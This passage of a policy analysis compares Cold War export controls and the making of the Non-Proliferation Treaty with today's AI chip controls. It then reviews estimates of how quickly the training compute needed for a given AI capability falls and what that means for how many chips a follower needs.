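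Cappiello argues that the decision of 1967 tied Soviet progress to Western innovation and, together with the export controls, widened the gap. If so, partial access contributed to this, because the prospect of buying and copying Western computers persuaded Moscow to neglect its own researchers. A complete embargo might have forced it to support them.

Lind and Mastanduno expect China to do better than the Soviet Union because its companies compete in world markets and are good at absorbing technology. They cite its roughly 80% share of world solar cell exports. But China built that industry with help from Australian academics and Californian venture capital, so it is better evidence of what China can do with open access than under an embargo. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC is a better example. Without ASML's best machines, it used older imported ones to make chips only somewhat behind TSMC's,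 though with fewer usable chips from each batch.

Levin and colleagues are less impressed, and see organisational problems in China like those that held back the Soviet Union. But Chinese companies have already trained AI models close to the American frontier, while the Soviet Union in 1985 still had no equivalent of a supercomputer from 1976. The United States cannot count on China's economy to waste the technology that gets past the controls, so slowing China depends more on the controls themselves.

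### Lists that keep growing

CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow military embargo. Lind and Mastanduno argue that embargo lists expand because most advanced technology has both civilian and military uses, governments want to punish a rival for other behaviour, and politicians fear looking soft.

CoCom faced pressure to lengthen its list of controlled goods. Mastanduno asks whether a ban on supercomputers should also have covered personal computers, which Soviet engineers might link together to get nearly the same power. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on restricting personal computers even though ordinary shops sold them. Crises added to the pressure. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in trucks from the Kama River factory, which Western companies had equipped, American politicians demanded to know why anyone had sold the equipment. A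 longer list means more licences to review and more lost sales for allies, who then have more reason to cheat.

But CoCom's lists could shrink too. In 1969 its members had made 42 items harder to sell to China than to the Soviet Union. By March 1975 they had dropped the stricter treatment for all of them except computers, according to Gong.

There was also a good technical argument for controlling more than finished weapons and computers. The CIA thought that complete factories or detailed production know-how could narrow a Soviet gap, at least temporarily. That supports the Bucy report's emphasis on manufacturing, but not controls on goods sold in ordinary shops. Mastanduno thinks export controls are worth the effort if the list stays short, but that even then they make only a "modest contribution" to staying ahead. The chip controls described in the previous section have already spread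 from processors to memory, chipmaking machines and rented computing power.

### Quarrels among allies

CoCom had nearly ideal conditions for agreeing on export controls. Most of its members were in military alliances against the Soviet Union, and trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most 10% of their total trade. Yet they still disagreed about computer exports. In October 1968 the American delegation insisted that China should get no computers at all, while Japan called tighter controls unacceptable. Britain wanted to relax the rules because its government was paying about half the cost of private research into high-performance computers and its companies needed customers.

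The worst dispute began after Poland's government declared martial law in 1981. The Reagan administration banned exports of equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Europe and applied the ban to European companies that used American parts. Britain and France passed laws forbidding their companies to comply. Lind and Mastanduno report that the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, it also left other CoCom members suspicious of American motives for years.

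Lax enforcement by one ally encouraged others to cheat. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment.

The controls also hurt American companies. A National Academy of Sciences panel estimated in 1987 that the United States lost 188,000 jobs and $9 billion a year because of them, according to the *Los Angeles Times*'s *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Yet the panel's report, the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, described controls that allies develop and apply together as an appropriate response to Soviet efforts to acquire technology.

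CoCom survived these quarrels and outlasted the Soviet Union itself. Its members even tightened their rules when they felt threatened, so the friction among them did not prove that the embargo had failed. Controlling exports to China may well cause more friction, since China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. There is also no committee that makes all suppliers act at once. Washington negotiates with them one at a time, and Chinese companies have used the delays to stockpile chips and machines.

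### Arms control on a separate track

CoCom was a denial-based control that neither limited its members' own weapons nor offered Moscow terms. In the early 1950s NATO concluded that it could not match the Warsaw Pact in numbers and would rely on better technology instead. Wallerstein and Snyder argue that this choice committed the alliance to denying the other side its technology and continually developing more. In the 1980s the Reagan administration tightened the embargo while building up American forces.

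CoCom's members assumed that Soviet agencies would try to divert whatever they could, and they hardly relied on Soviet cooperation, according to the National Research Council's *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994). President Nixon did offer to relax some trade restrictions in return for better Soviet behaviour, and US State Department officials at times favoured easing technology controls to win arms control agreements. But other CoCom members refused to let the committee become a political instrument.

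Separately from the embargo, Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on their own weapons and worked together to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other states. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower only two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. CoCom also restricted Soviet access to the fast computers that missile defence needs, and in 1985 the CIA still expected the lack of a supercomputer to constrain the Soviet programme. The treaty and the embargo both held back Soviet missile defence, but only the treaty held back the American programme.

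The two policies also overlapped in 1987. Members of Congress smashed Toshiba products with sledgehammers outside the Capitol that year because of the milling machines. The embargo stayed in place when Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty in December to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and admit each other's inspectors.

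A crisis could still set back both technology trade and arms control. After the invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter stopped licensing technology exports to the Soviet Union and asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. But the embargo itself did not prevent arms control agreements, though it gave Moscow a lasting grievance.

The two policies would be harder to separate for AI than they were in the Cold War, when CoCom withheld computers and machine tools and the treaties counted missiles and launch sites. An agreement on advanced AI would probably have to count chips, which the United States is now withholding from China.

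## How nuclear nonproliferation came to include the rival superpower

In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put nuclear technology under international control. Twenty years later it was helping the United States write the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, both could keep their nuclear weapons, but almost every other state that joined had to forgo them.

### The Baruch Plan

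On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the plan to the 12-member UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect all countries. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up in stages. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the country would take each step only after the matching stage of international control was in place.

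Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out the controls. Each order left one side exposed. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own weapons research under Baruch's plan while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check whether Moscow was building some.

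The two sides also disagreed about punishment. Baruch wanted to stop any state that broke the rules from using its Security Council veto to protect itself. Moscow would not give up the veto, which was its main protection in an organisation where it usually lost votes. When the Commission voted on 31 December, ten members supported the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet delegation objected that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*. The plan had no chance in the Security Council and had failed by early 1947.

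Stalin's papers, which the historian David Holloway examines in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest that different wording would not have saved the plan. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely, and they added a proposal for permanent inspections after the Americans criticised them for offering none. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up his.

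That is one man's recollection, but it fits what Stalin did. He expected to have a bomb before long, so he had much to lose from a freeze. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### What changed in the 1960s

In the 1950s both superpowers gave nuclear technology to client states and sometimes helped allies to develop weapons, as Nicholas Miller notes in *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015). Both superpowers came to regret this. France tested a bomb in 1960 and later left NATO's military command. China, which had received Soviet help, quarrelled with Moscow and tested a bomb in October 1964.

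American officials expected many more countries to acquire nuclear weapons. In February 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that eight more would have them within ten years, as Alberque (2017) recounts in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*. A month later Kennedy warned publicly that there could be as many as 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s.

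Of all the countries that might acquire nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union most feared West Germany. Washington did not want a West German bomb either, but its plan to prevent one alarmed Moscow. The Kennedy administration proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of ships carrying nuclear missiles, with crews from several NATO countries. Kennedy's advisers hoped it would give West Germany a large enough role that it would not want its own bomb. The United States would have a veto over firing the missiles, but Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, predicted that West Germany would try to replace unanimous decisions with majority votes.

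Soviet leaders were willing to accept NATO's existing arrangements. The United States kept nuclear weapons in Europe under its own guard, and allied forces could use some of them in a war, but only after the American president released them. In October 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his allies that he would not oppose this as long as a nonproliferation agreement kept nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Polish leader Władysław Gomułka objected strongly and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces by name.

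Washington eventually gave up the fleet, a smaller sacrifice than it seemed because France opposed the idea and Britain had misgivings. In December 1964 President Johnson told officials to stop pressing the allies to accept it, then leaked the order so that Moscow would hear of it. NATO instead set up a committee in which West Germany and other allies could discuss nuclear planning. In Alberque's summary, the Soviet Union gave up its larger aim of weakening NATO in exchange for guarantees that West Germany would not control nuclear weapons in peacetime.

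The two governments worked out much of this in New York in the autumn of 1966. The Soviet record of the talks, published as the Digital Archive's *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), shows how much they already agreed on. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, warned that some countries were "in their seventh month of nuclear pregnancy". He did not want to tie the treaty to disarmament, and Gromyko, by then foreign minister, complained that India was setting impossible conditions of that kind. After asking that the remark stay out of the official record, Rusk also said that the United States and NATO had their own reasons never to let West Germany fire nuclear weapons.

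They still had to agree on the wording. Gromyko wanted an explicit ban on giving nuclear weapons to military alliances. William Foster, an American negotiator, thought this would humiliate the allies who had supported the fleet. He suggested a ban on transfers to anyone "whomsoever", which could cover an alliance without mentioning one. The final treaty bans transfers "to any recipient whatsoever".

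In June 1967 Rusk and Gromyko settled everything except the inspection clause, according to *Nuclear Treaty* (1967) in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted the draft treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva on 24 August. The inspection clause took until January 1968, largely because the members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, wanted to keep their own inspectors.

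The treaty's vague wording led to a dispute in 2015, when Russia accused NATO of violating it by training pilots from non-nuclear countries to use American bombs. Alberque argues that the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the text to allow this, and the record of their 1966 talks supports him. But in those talks Gromyko also warned against signing an agreement that the two sides could interpret differently.

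### The treaty's exchange

The treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Its five nuclear-weapon states are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The first two had written most of the text. The table shows who gained from each main article.

| Article | Obligation | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states do not give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and do not help other states make them | The Soviet Union, because of West Germany; the United States, because of the wider spread |
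| II | All other members do not make or acquire nuclear weapons | Both superpowers, and every state whose neighbours also abstain |
| III | Members without weapons accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); all members export nuclear material to such states only under inspection | States that need to trust an abstaining neighbour |
| IV | All members may use nuclear energy peacefully, and those able to do so share equipment and knowledge | States without weapons, and companies with reactors to sell |
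| VI | All members negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | States without weapons, if the negotiations succeed |

Articles I and II of the NPT required very little of the superpowers. By 1968 neither wanted to give nuclear weapons to other states, and both could still build as many as they liked for themselves. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have limited its own programme, whereas the NPT mainly limited third parties.

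Articles IV and VI were meant to make the treaty acceptable to those third parties. American officials knew that states without nuclear weapons feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status", according to memoranda in the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*. They wanted the nuclear powers to accept some obligations to make the treaty look more balanced.

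These promises may not have been worth much. Eliza Gheorghe, reviewing research by Dane Swango in *Forum, No. 8*, reports that the United States was already sharing civilian nuclear technology when this suited its interests, and continued to do so. Francis Gavin, who introduces the forum, doubts that either superpower took Article IV or Article VI very seriously. Security guarantees and the threat of sanctions also kept states from building weapons. For many governments, the treaty's main benefit was probably that their neighbours had signed it too.

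### Collusion between rivals

In one familiar account, the NPT is a grand bargain in which most states gave up the bomb in exchange for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. In another, it is a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (*Journal of Politics*, 2015), combines the two accounts using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

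In their account, most states would prefer that neither they nor their neighbours have nuclear weapons than that everybody does. These states will abstain if they can count on the others to do the same. A few states want the bomb regardless. If nobody stops them, their neighbours have to reconsider abstaining, and the voluntary restraint collapses.

The superpowers can stop these few states by threatening them or withholding help, but doing so may mean losing an ally or paying for its defence. The superpowers can bear this only if most states comply without pressure, so the cartel depends on the bargain.

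Each superpower also had to trust the other to help enforce nonproliferation. If the United States cut off aid to a friendly government that was building a bomb, the Soviet Union could offer that government protection and technology. The United States would then lose a partner without stopping the bomb. Maddux and Macdonald explain in *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) that the superpowers colluded partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly so that neither could exploit the other in this way.

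Finally, each superpower must think nuclear weapons are dangerous even in the hands of its own friends. Coe and Vaynman argue that this condition was missing in the 1950s, when each saw advantages in arming selected clients, and that trouble with France and China changed the superpowers' minds. Coe and Vaynman call the result collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain states. They tested the theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and the data supported its predictions. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

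Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviewed the article for the forum, accepts that the superpowers colluded but doubts the article's explanation of why. He argues that Moscow's main concern was always Germany. In his view, the larger change was that the Soviet Union could now strike American cities, which made both sides want a stable Europe. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat who said the treaty was aimed at West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension.

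The 1966 talks fit Nuti's account of the motives fairly well, since Gromyko kept bringing up West Germany. They also fit Coe and Vaynman's account of the method, because two hostile governments were privately deciding what a third could have and agreeing not to let disarmament get in the way.

But the superpowers colluded selectively, enforcing the rules less strictly when they needed the country that was breaking them. Moscow did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974, because West Germany had already signed the treaty and India could help to balance China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington needed Pakistan. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

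### A supplier outside and a rival inside

China had nuclear weapons from 1964 but did not join the NPT until 1992, as McGuire noted on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast. For most of that time, it could give other countries substantial help in building a bomb and had not promised to withhold that help.

In the early 1980s China reportedly gave Pakistan a tested bomb design and enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs. The most detailed account comes from A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and is not a neutral source. If his account is broadly right, one supplier outside the regime saved Pakistan years of work that the superpowers could have made much harder.

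The trade continued for a time after China joined the treaty. In 1996 American officials concluded that a Chinese state company had sold magnets to Pakistan for use in centrifuges that enrich uranium. But Washington could now invoke China's treaty obligations, and later that year China promised not to help nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors.

The Soviet Union helped write the rules for nuclear exporters. India had made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the test persuaded Washington that civilian exports needed tighter limits. Over the next two years, the Soviet Union and six other supplier countries founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed on which exports should require inspection and agreed to restrain sales of the technology for enriching uranium and separating plutonium.

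Much of the difficulty came from American allies. France and West Germany were trying to break into a market that the superpowers dominated, and offered buyers sensitive technology to win reactor contracts. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, worked hard to bring in France, which had not signed the NPT. France later agreed to stop such exports. West Germany resisted pressure from the Carter administration to cancel a 1975 deal with Brazil.

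If the Soviet Union had stayed out, France and West Germany could have argued that it would make any sale they refused. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, an article in *International Security*, argues more generally that fewer countries can get what they need for a bomb when suppliers act as a cartel, and that great-power rivalry makes such a cartel harder to maintain.

### Failures and unkept promises

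India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Near the end of the treaty negotiations, American officials had warned that a country could legally come close to a bomb as a member and then leave, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

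When Washington could not stop a friendly country from building a bomb, it tried to limit the damage. Bell (2023) lists deals to keep the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals opaque. A secret bomb puts less pressure on neighbouring countries to build their own than a publicly tested one, though this falls far short of the treaty's aim.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 25 that Kennedy feared. McNamara's forecast implied 12 by 1973, but the actual number was about six, counting Israel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty explains little of that early restraint, because it came into force only in 1970. Bell also credits American pressure on West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan. I think the treaty helped mainly by making such pressure easier to apply and harder for the other superpower to undercut.

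At the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's first review conference in 1975, states without nuclear weapons criticised the superpowers for making so little progress on disarmament. The American and Russian arsenals have shrunk a great deal since the 1980s, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers has disarmed. In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Petrovics (2026) recommended in January that Washington accept a Russian offer to extend New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, for only one more year.

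The broken promise has not destroyed the treaty, probably because most members care more about their neighbours' restraint than about the superpowers' arsenals.

### Whether it took a crisis

McGuire thinks fear has to come before agreement. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations produced "zero substantive results" until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within nine months of the crisis, the two governments had agreed on a hotline and a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Chinese leaders have never been through anything comparable, so he expects them to be less willing to accept limits on AI.

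The United States and the Soviet Union were among the 12 countries that began negotiating the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in Washington in February 1956. Both stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, though the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In 1959 both signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica.

McGuire could fairly reply that these steps required little sacrifice or did not last. None placed a lasting limit on weapons either side wanted. Nuti also thinks the crises over Berlin and Cuba taught both governments how dangerous the world had become. The weaker claim that the Cuban crisis made serious limits much easier to agree on is quite plausible.

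But the Cuban missile crisis did not produce the NPT. Washington gave Moscow a draft in April 1963, six months after the crisis, and the talks stalled over the proposed NATO fleet. The two governments agreed only after the United States had dropped the fleet and China had tested a bomb. Miller sees a pattern of governments acting after a shock. China's test preceded the NPT, India's preceded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the exposure of Khan's smuggling network preceded tighter controls on centrifuge parts. In each case, the shock was that a third party had obtained the technology, and the superpowers had not come close to war with each other over it.

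McGuire advises the United States to widen its lead in AI until China wants an agreement. In the nuclear case, Moscow refused an agreement in 1946, when the American lead was greatest, and the NPT came as the Soviet Union approached parity. The refusal fits McGuire's view that China will refuse for as long as it believes it can catch up, since Stalin believed the Soviet Union could. But the history of the NPT includes no example of a rival that signed because it had given up hope of catching up.

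Rivals can also cooperate on narrow safety measures without a treaty. McGuire says Washington quietly worked with Moscow on permissive action links, coded locks that make a stolen nuclear weapon much harder to use.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and nobody can copy. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb could take about 8 kilograms of plutonium. AI chips can be counted too, but even a perfect count would not bring back a model that someone has stolen or published. Most work done on AI chips is also harmless, so finding many of them proves much less than finding a secret store of plutonium.

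Nuclear programmes were slow as well. Even with stolen American designs, the Soviet crash programme took four years. This gave diplomats time to negotiate, and the main talks on the NPT ran from July 1965 to April 1968, according to *The Nonproliferation Treaty*, a history of the negotiations. With training compute doubling every six months, the largest training runs would grow about 45-fold over talks of that length, so any limit in the first draft would be badly out of date before anyone signed.

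The biggest difference between nuclear technology and AI may be commercial. Companies sell reactors and fuel, but there has never been a large legal market for nuclear bombs. A country can run power stations without owning a weapon, so it was possible to offer countries nuclear power in exchange for giving up nuclear weapons. An AI company sells access to the same general abilities that worry governments. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help to repair them or to exploit them. It would therefore be hard to define what members of an AI agreement modelled on the NPT could still have. The prospect of sales was enough to lead France and West Germany to supply dangerous nuclear technology, and AI developers and their governments have far more money at stake.

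The gas centrifuge was an early warning to the nuclear powers of what happens when a dangerous technology becomes easier to use. In the 1960s British officials worried that a country might secretly enrich uranium "in a garage or cellar", and considered whether the NPT would need revision. The United States preferred to rely on secrecy. Britain then developed centrifuges jointly with the Netherlands and West Germany, partly to monitor West Germany. A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor on the project, took the designs home to Pakistan in the 1970s and later sold the technology to other countries.

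A centrifuge plant still needs thousands of precise machines and a supply of uranium. But McGuire worries that better algorithms could eventually let a small open-weight AI model on an ordinary computer do what governments most fear.

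## How fast the cost of a given AI capability falls

The most advanced AI models cost more to train every year, which limits how many companies can lead. But the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls over time, so matching the best model of a year or two earlier costs less. How fast this cost falls determines how soon others can follow.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Over that period, the compute used to develop the top-scoring model rose by a factor of nearly 5,000. The least compute any major developer used to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 50. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000.

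### The formula and the causes

If the cost of a fixed capability halves at regular intervals, then

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Here C₀ is the training compute the capability initially requires, t is the time since then, and h is the halving time. With a halving time of eight months, the required compute falls to a half after eight months, a quarter after 16 and a sixty-fourth after four years. Many researchers report the factor by which the required compute falls in a year, which is 2^(12/h) when h is in months. A halving time of eight months gives a factor of 2.8, and a factor of ten corresponds to a halving time of 3.6 months.

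Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same result with fewer operations. The biggest known step was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which after 2017 replaced an older design called the LSTM. Researchers usually count better training data as algorithmic progress too, since a developer that filters out junk text needs less compute to reach a given score.

Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of a capability without reducing the number of operations it requires. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If the number of operations required also halves every eight months, the cost halves every six months, because the two rates add (1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6). The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard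 test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Followers can also save compute by distilling a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation reduces the compute needed to copy a capability but does not help anyone reach it first.

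### Estimates of the halving time

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The paper uses 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation that predicts how well a model guesses the next piece of text from its size, the amount of its training data and its publication date. In the equation, each passing year has the same effect as multiplying the model's size and data by constant factors, and the halving time is calculated from those factors. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

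Estimates that include some post-training tend to show faster declines. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into one scale of capability. It compares large and small versions of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much compute alone improves a model, then attributes the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute required for a given capability falls sixfold a year, halving in under five months. The result depends heavily on which generation of Llama is used, with one giving fourfold a year and another twentyfold.

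*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a much faster fall. MIRI researchers have proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. For each of several capability levels, the paper fits a line through the models that successively reached that level with the least compute. The median fall in required compute was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold, equivalent to halving times of 2.9 and 2 months.

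Those averages are unreliable as exact numbers. In the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, the rates for individual levels range from twofold to almost 30,000-fold a year. A commenter pointed out that developers may have tuned newer models to the tests, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shift part of the cost from training to use. The commenter also suspected that two unusually inefficient models had produced the result, but the median stayed at 16-fold without them. The author forecast a 20-fold rate for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

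Much of the disagreement is about what to measure, as data from Mertens and colleagues illustrate. Between early 2023 and late 2024, methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, a halving time of about seven months. Over a similar period, the record for the least compute used to reach a given score halved roughly every four and a half months among major developers and every two months among all developers. A government worried about proliferation should pay more attention to the records, because a single efficient developer is enough to release a dangerous model. But a model that sets a record on one test may do little else well.

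Estimates that agree may still measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three widely cited halving times of six to eight months. Two are for training, and the third is for the cost of running a model, which fell mostly because of distillation.

Some recent work suggests slower progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and data of successive years from 2019 to 2025. The compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of only 1.57 a year, halving about every 18 months. For *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined thousands of models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tests, the best scores for a given amount of pre-training compute stayed close to those predicted from earlier models,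 though scores in mathematics kept rising.

Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is that the cost of a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. That puts the halving time between two months and a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) still found that estimates differed by an order of magnitude. A halving time of eight months looks cautious for a follower that can learn from stronger models, but it may be too fast for one that works alone from published methods.

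### Gains that appear only at large scale

A constant halving time assumes that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by retraining small models with individual improvements removed. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances for improvements they could not test, the total saving for small models was less than a factor of 100, compared with a statistical estimate of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

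They attribute this to the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with compute. In their experiments it rose from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical large training budget in 2023, all the improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year, which is a halving time of 11 months. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the reduction over a decade might be only 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports other design changes whose compute reductions relative to a standard transformer also increase with scale.

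If this is right, much of the measured progress came from a few inventions that helped more as budgets grew, and small developers gained less from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only with enough compute to exploit them, so capabilities stagnate once compute stops growing. The cost of a fixed capability would also fall more slowly over time, because each new method would save less on a training run that earlier methods had already shrunk.

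The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI notes that the experiments with LSTMs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so applying their results to frontier models means extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. Some gains may also shrink with scale. In the experiments by Patel and Han, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better model designs by only 3.7, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text.

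The small training runs in these experiments use very little compute. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs 10^16 FLOP in 25 seconds. Three of them could perform the 10^22 FLOP of the 2023 budget in about four months, enough to obtain nearly all of the transformer's estimated advantage. Dependence on scale is a serious obstacle for a hobbyist, but it matters to a company or government with thousands of chips only if the next important inventions need far larger training runs than the last ones did.

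A shortage of chips could also change which methods researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers with a fixed supply of compute might invent methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

### An illustrative count of chips

Suppose some dangerous capability requires a training run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the level that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. This number is illustrative, and nobody knows how much compute AGI or any particular dangerous capability would require.

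A chip that performs 4×10^14 operations a second, about what an H100 achieves in practice, performs about 4.1×10^21 operations in 120 days. The developer therefore needs about 241,000 chips, which would cost about $8 billion at the H100's original price. If the computation required halves every eight months, it halves six times in four years. About 3,800 of the same chips are then enough, at a cost of about $130 million. If hardware performance per dollar also doubles every two years, the cost falls to about $32 million.

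If the number of chips needed halved every 18 months, the developer would still need 38,000 after four years. The number would take nine years to fall to 3,800.

| Halving time | Similar estimate | Chips needed after two years | Chips needed after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Patel and Han, small models | 96,000 | 38,000 |
| 11 months | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 53,000 | 12,000 |
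| 8 months | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 30,000 | 3,800 |
| 3.6 months | Epoch AI's best guess | 2,400 | 24 |

The figure of 24 chips in the last row is hard to believe, because a rate measured over two years may not last for four. Epoch AI raises a similar doubt about past progress. At tenfold a year, methods would have improved about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart, but the two models' algorithms do not look that different.

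The halving time matters much more for small groups than for a major power. Few criminal organisations could assemble 38,000 chips, but Huawei's data centre at Horinger already holds more than twice that number.

### Why the leader can stay ahead

Falling costs do not necessarily close the gap between leaders and followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of improved efficiency. Reaching a given performance costs less, so more developers can do it (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect).

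In the example with an eight-month halving time, the access effect lets a newcomer with 3,800 chips build a model that once required 241,000. But a leader that still has its 241,000 chips can use the same improvements to train a more advanced model, one that would originally have required 6.4×10^28 FLOP.

Leaders have also kept buying more chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that hardware investment has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade, while each dollar has also bought more computing power. Together with better algorithms, this has increased the leading developers' effective compute about tenfold each year. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to it.

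A lead is worth less when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Pilz and colleagues point out that further progress there hardly matters and latecomers can catch up. In direct competition such as financial trading, however, even a small lead may bring most of the profit.

For dangerous capabilities, the leader's advantage mostly gives it time to prepare. The developers with the most compute will probably encounter a new danger first, and could use their stronger models to find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This approach may work less well in biology, where an attack could be much easier than a defence. A model that can help someone start a pandemic is still dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere.

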